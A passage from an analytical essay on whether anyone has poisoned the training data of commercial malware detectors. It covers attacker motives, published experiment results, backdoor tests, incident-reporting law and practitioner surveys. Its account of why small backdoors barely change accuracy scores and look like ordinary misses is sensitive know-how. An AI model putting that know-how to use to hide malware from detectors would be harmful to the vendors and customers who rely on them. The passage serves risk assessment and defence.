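A state has the patience and money to tolerate poisoning's delays and high failure rate, and it may want to get many different tools past the same product over several years. But it can also pay for other ways to break in, and poisoning leaves evidence. The planted files could stay in several companies' collections indefinitely, and an investigator who later recognised the pattern could use it to link every operation that had relied on it.

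Attackers have more reason to use poisoning when they want a harmless program blocked. Evasion doesn't work for this, because they don't control the copy of the program on a customer's machine. They have to change the vendor's verdict, through a signature, a false report or the training data.

A dishonest competitor might want detectors to block a rival's harmless program. One of the targets in the Bi-Iocane experiments was the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus. With five planted files, six of the eight research detectors misclassified it as malware, and with 100 planted files all eight did. Across all 30 harmless targets, though, blocking succeeded 87.5% of the time with 100 planted files per target, compared with 96.7% for hiding malware. A competitor would also risk its reputation and a lawsuit, unlike an anonymous criminal.

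### Would anyone notice?

A vendor would soon hear if its product started blocking a popular program, but it might not recognise this as an attack. Vendors deal with false positives all the time, and an analyst can correct one without finding out what caused it.

Vendors can also notice when a model gets worse overall. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and one reported that an "over-prevalent family of malware" had warped a model so that it performed worse than its predecessor, which affected its deployment. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter and said it was not an attack. Somebody noticed the damage and looked for a cause, which supports the argument from rarity. But the case also shows that too many similar files can distort a real malware model, and that investigators may have to decide whether the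 cause was an accident or an attack.

Filtering would catch some planted files before training. In a preliminary experiment with 12,500 files, Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter that accepted a file only if three models agreed on it. It stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware, but the most damaging files in the experiment were lightly altered. The filter also rejected about 15% of the clean data, a serious loss for a vendor that is already short of goodware.

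A backdoor that hides a small amount of malware is much harder to notice. If a vendor tests a new detector on a million files and none of them contains the attacker's pattern, the backdoor has no effect on the result. If 50 contain it and the detector misses them all, accuracy falls by 0.005 percentage points. In the Jigsaw Puzzle experiments, the clean detector scored 0.926 on a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and the backdoored ones scored between 0.923 and 0.928.

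The vendor might still find the hidden malware, for example after it infected a customer's machine. It would look like an ordinary miss, since detectors miss some malware even when nobody has poisoned their training data. An analyst would probably block the file, label it malicious and add it to the next training set, which could weaken the backdoor without anyone learning that it existed. To find the cause, the analyst would have to work out which feature had made the file look clean, then trace that feature to a group of training files that are harmless and correctly labelled.

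MNTD, one of the specialised tests for backdoors, trains thousands of small models, half of them deliberately backdoored, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. Yang and colleagues trained 4,608 models to try it on the backdoor designed by Severi and colleagues. It scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it did not reliably detect the narrower backdoor that Yang and colleagues had designed.

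A company that thinks an attack is unlikely has little reason to pay for this kind of protection. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many attacks on machine learning are too improbable, or too easy to prevent by other means, to justify models built to resist them. In their simplest calculation, which concerns evasion, all errors cost the same and a resistant model stops nearly every attack. A company should then give up no more accuracy than

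accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. If attacks make up 0.01% of cases, the limit is less than a hundredth of a point. This is sensible for most businesses, though Raff and colleagues single out malware detection as a field where the risk matters more. But the reasoning could be circular if companies don't look for poisoning because few cases are known, and so few are known because nobody is looking.

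### Would anyone publish?

The law does little to make such cases public. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, point to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents. It is therefore unlikely to cover a model that only classifies files. Broader cybersecurity laws, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, may require a vendor to report a serious incident in its product to the authorities, but such a report does not necessarily become public.

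The number of known cases also depends on what counts as an incident. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as one that leads to harm, such as damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. By that definition, a vendor that found planted files before training on them would have no incident to report, nor would one that found a backdoor nobody had used. Their reporting scheme became the basis for a standard at ETSI, a European standards body, so the definition may spread.

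Publication therefore depends largely on vendors' goodwill. Microsoft, McAfee and Google all described attacks voluntarily. Vendors can also benefit from publishing, because a warning may get others to fix a shared weakness. But Batchelder and Jia listed damage to the industry's reputation among the reasons to take such attacks seriously. The same worry could persuade a vendor to keep quiet, because it would have to admit that a criminal had influenced its product's training.

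According to Bieringer and colleagues, most public databases take their cases from media reports rather than from the companies affected, so a case that a vendor keeps to itself will seldom appear in them. Published reports often lack detail too. *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, which gathered 32 AI security incidents, found that the reports left out information needed to investigate the attackers' motives. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked frameworks for responding to and reporting AI incidents third among the most cost-effective things to work on.

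### What practitioners say in private

Anonymous surveys can reveal cases that companies would not publish, but the early ones found more concern about attacks than experience of them. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Ten of the 28 said poisoning was the attack that would affect them most, more than named any other attack. The interviewers thought this might be partly because Microsoft's chatbot Tay was so well known. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Most of their security staff could not have detected an attack on a model, so the lack of reported cases in 2020 was weak evidence that attacks were rare.

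In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of the 139 respondents (17.3%) said somebody had circumvented an AI system where they worked. Only five of them described something recognisable as an attack on machine learning, and two of those five described poisoning. One of these two accounts was vague. In the other, insiders sabotaged the labelling of training data. They were employees of a partner company who feared that automation would replace them, and no outsider planted a file. Respondents who explained why poisoning didn't concern them most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the data (14 people). Eight doubted that anyone would be motivated to try.

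A more recent figure is far higher. ISMS.online's *The state of information security report 2025* surveyed 3,001 information security workers in Britain and the United States. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, 26% said their organisation had suffered a data poisoning attack.

The ISMS.online survey covered information security staff in general, so its result doesn't mean that a quarter of malware detectors were affected. ISMS.online also sells compliance services and benefits from concern about such risks. Respondents may have used the term loosely, too. In the 2022 survey, only about a fifth of those who reported a circumvention described an attack on machine learning, while others described data breaches or stolen computing power. Still, the two surveys are three years apart and used different questions, so the older one doesn't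 refute the newer one.

### How much the silence should count

The more likely a real case was to become public, the more the lack of known cases should lower a reader's estimate that one has occurred. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that somebody has successfully poisoned a commercial malware detector. If such an attack had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of known cases should lower the reader's estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. A reader who considers the 90% and 10% figures equally likely to be right should end up at about 33%.

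An attack becomes public only if the vendor both recognises and publishes it, so the chance of an attack becoming public could easily be as low as 10%. That would be the chance if vendors recognised one attack in five and published half of those. Nobody has a good estimate of either number. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50 in a way that suggested guessing, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

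The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against frequent poisoning than against a single case. If each successful attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance of 50 attacks all staying secret would be only about 0.5%. But the attacks may not be independent, since vendors could miss all 50 if they share the same blind spot.

The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence that nobody has used training data to block popular software on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that nobody has used it to hide malware. When a detector blocks a widely used program, customers and the developer complain, and outsiders can confirm the error. A backdoor that hides a few malicious files produces no such complaints.
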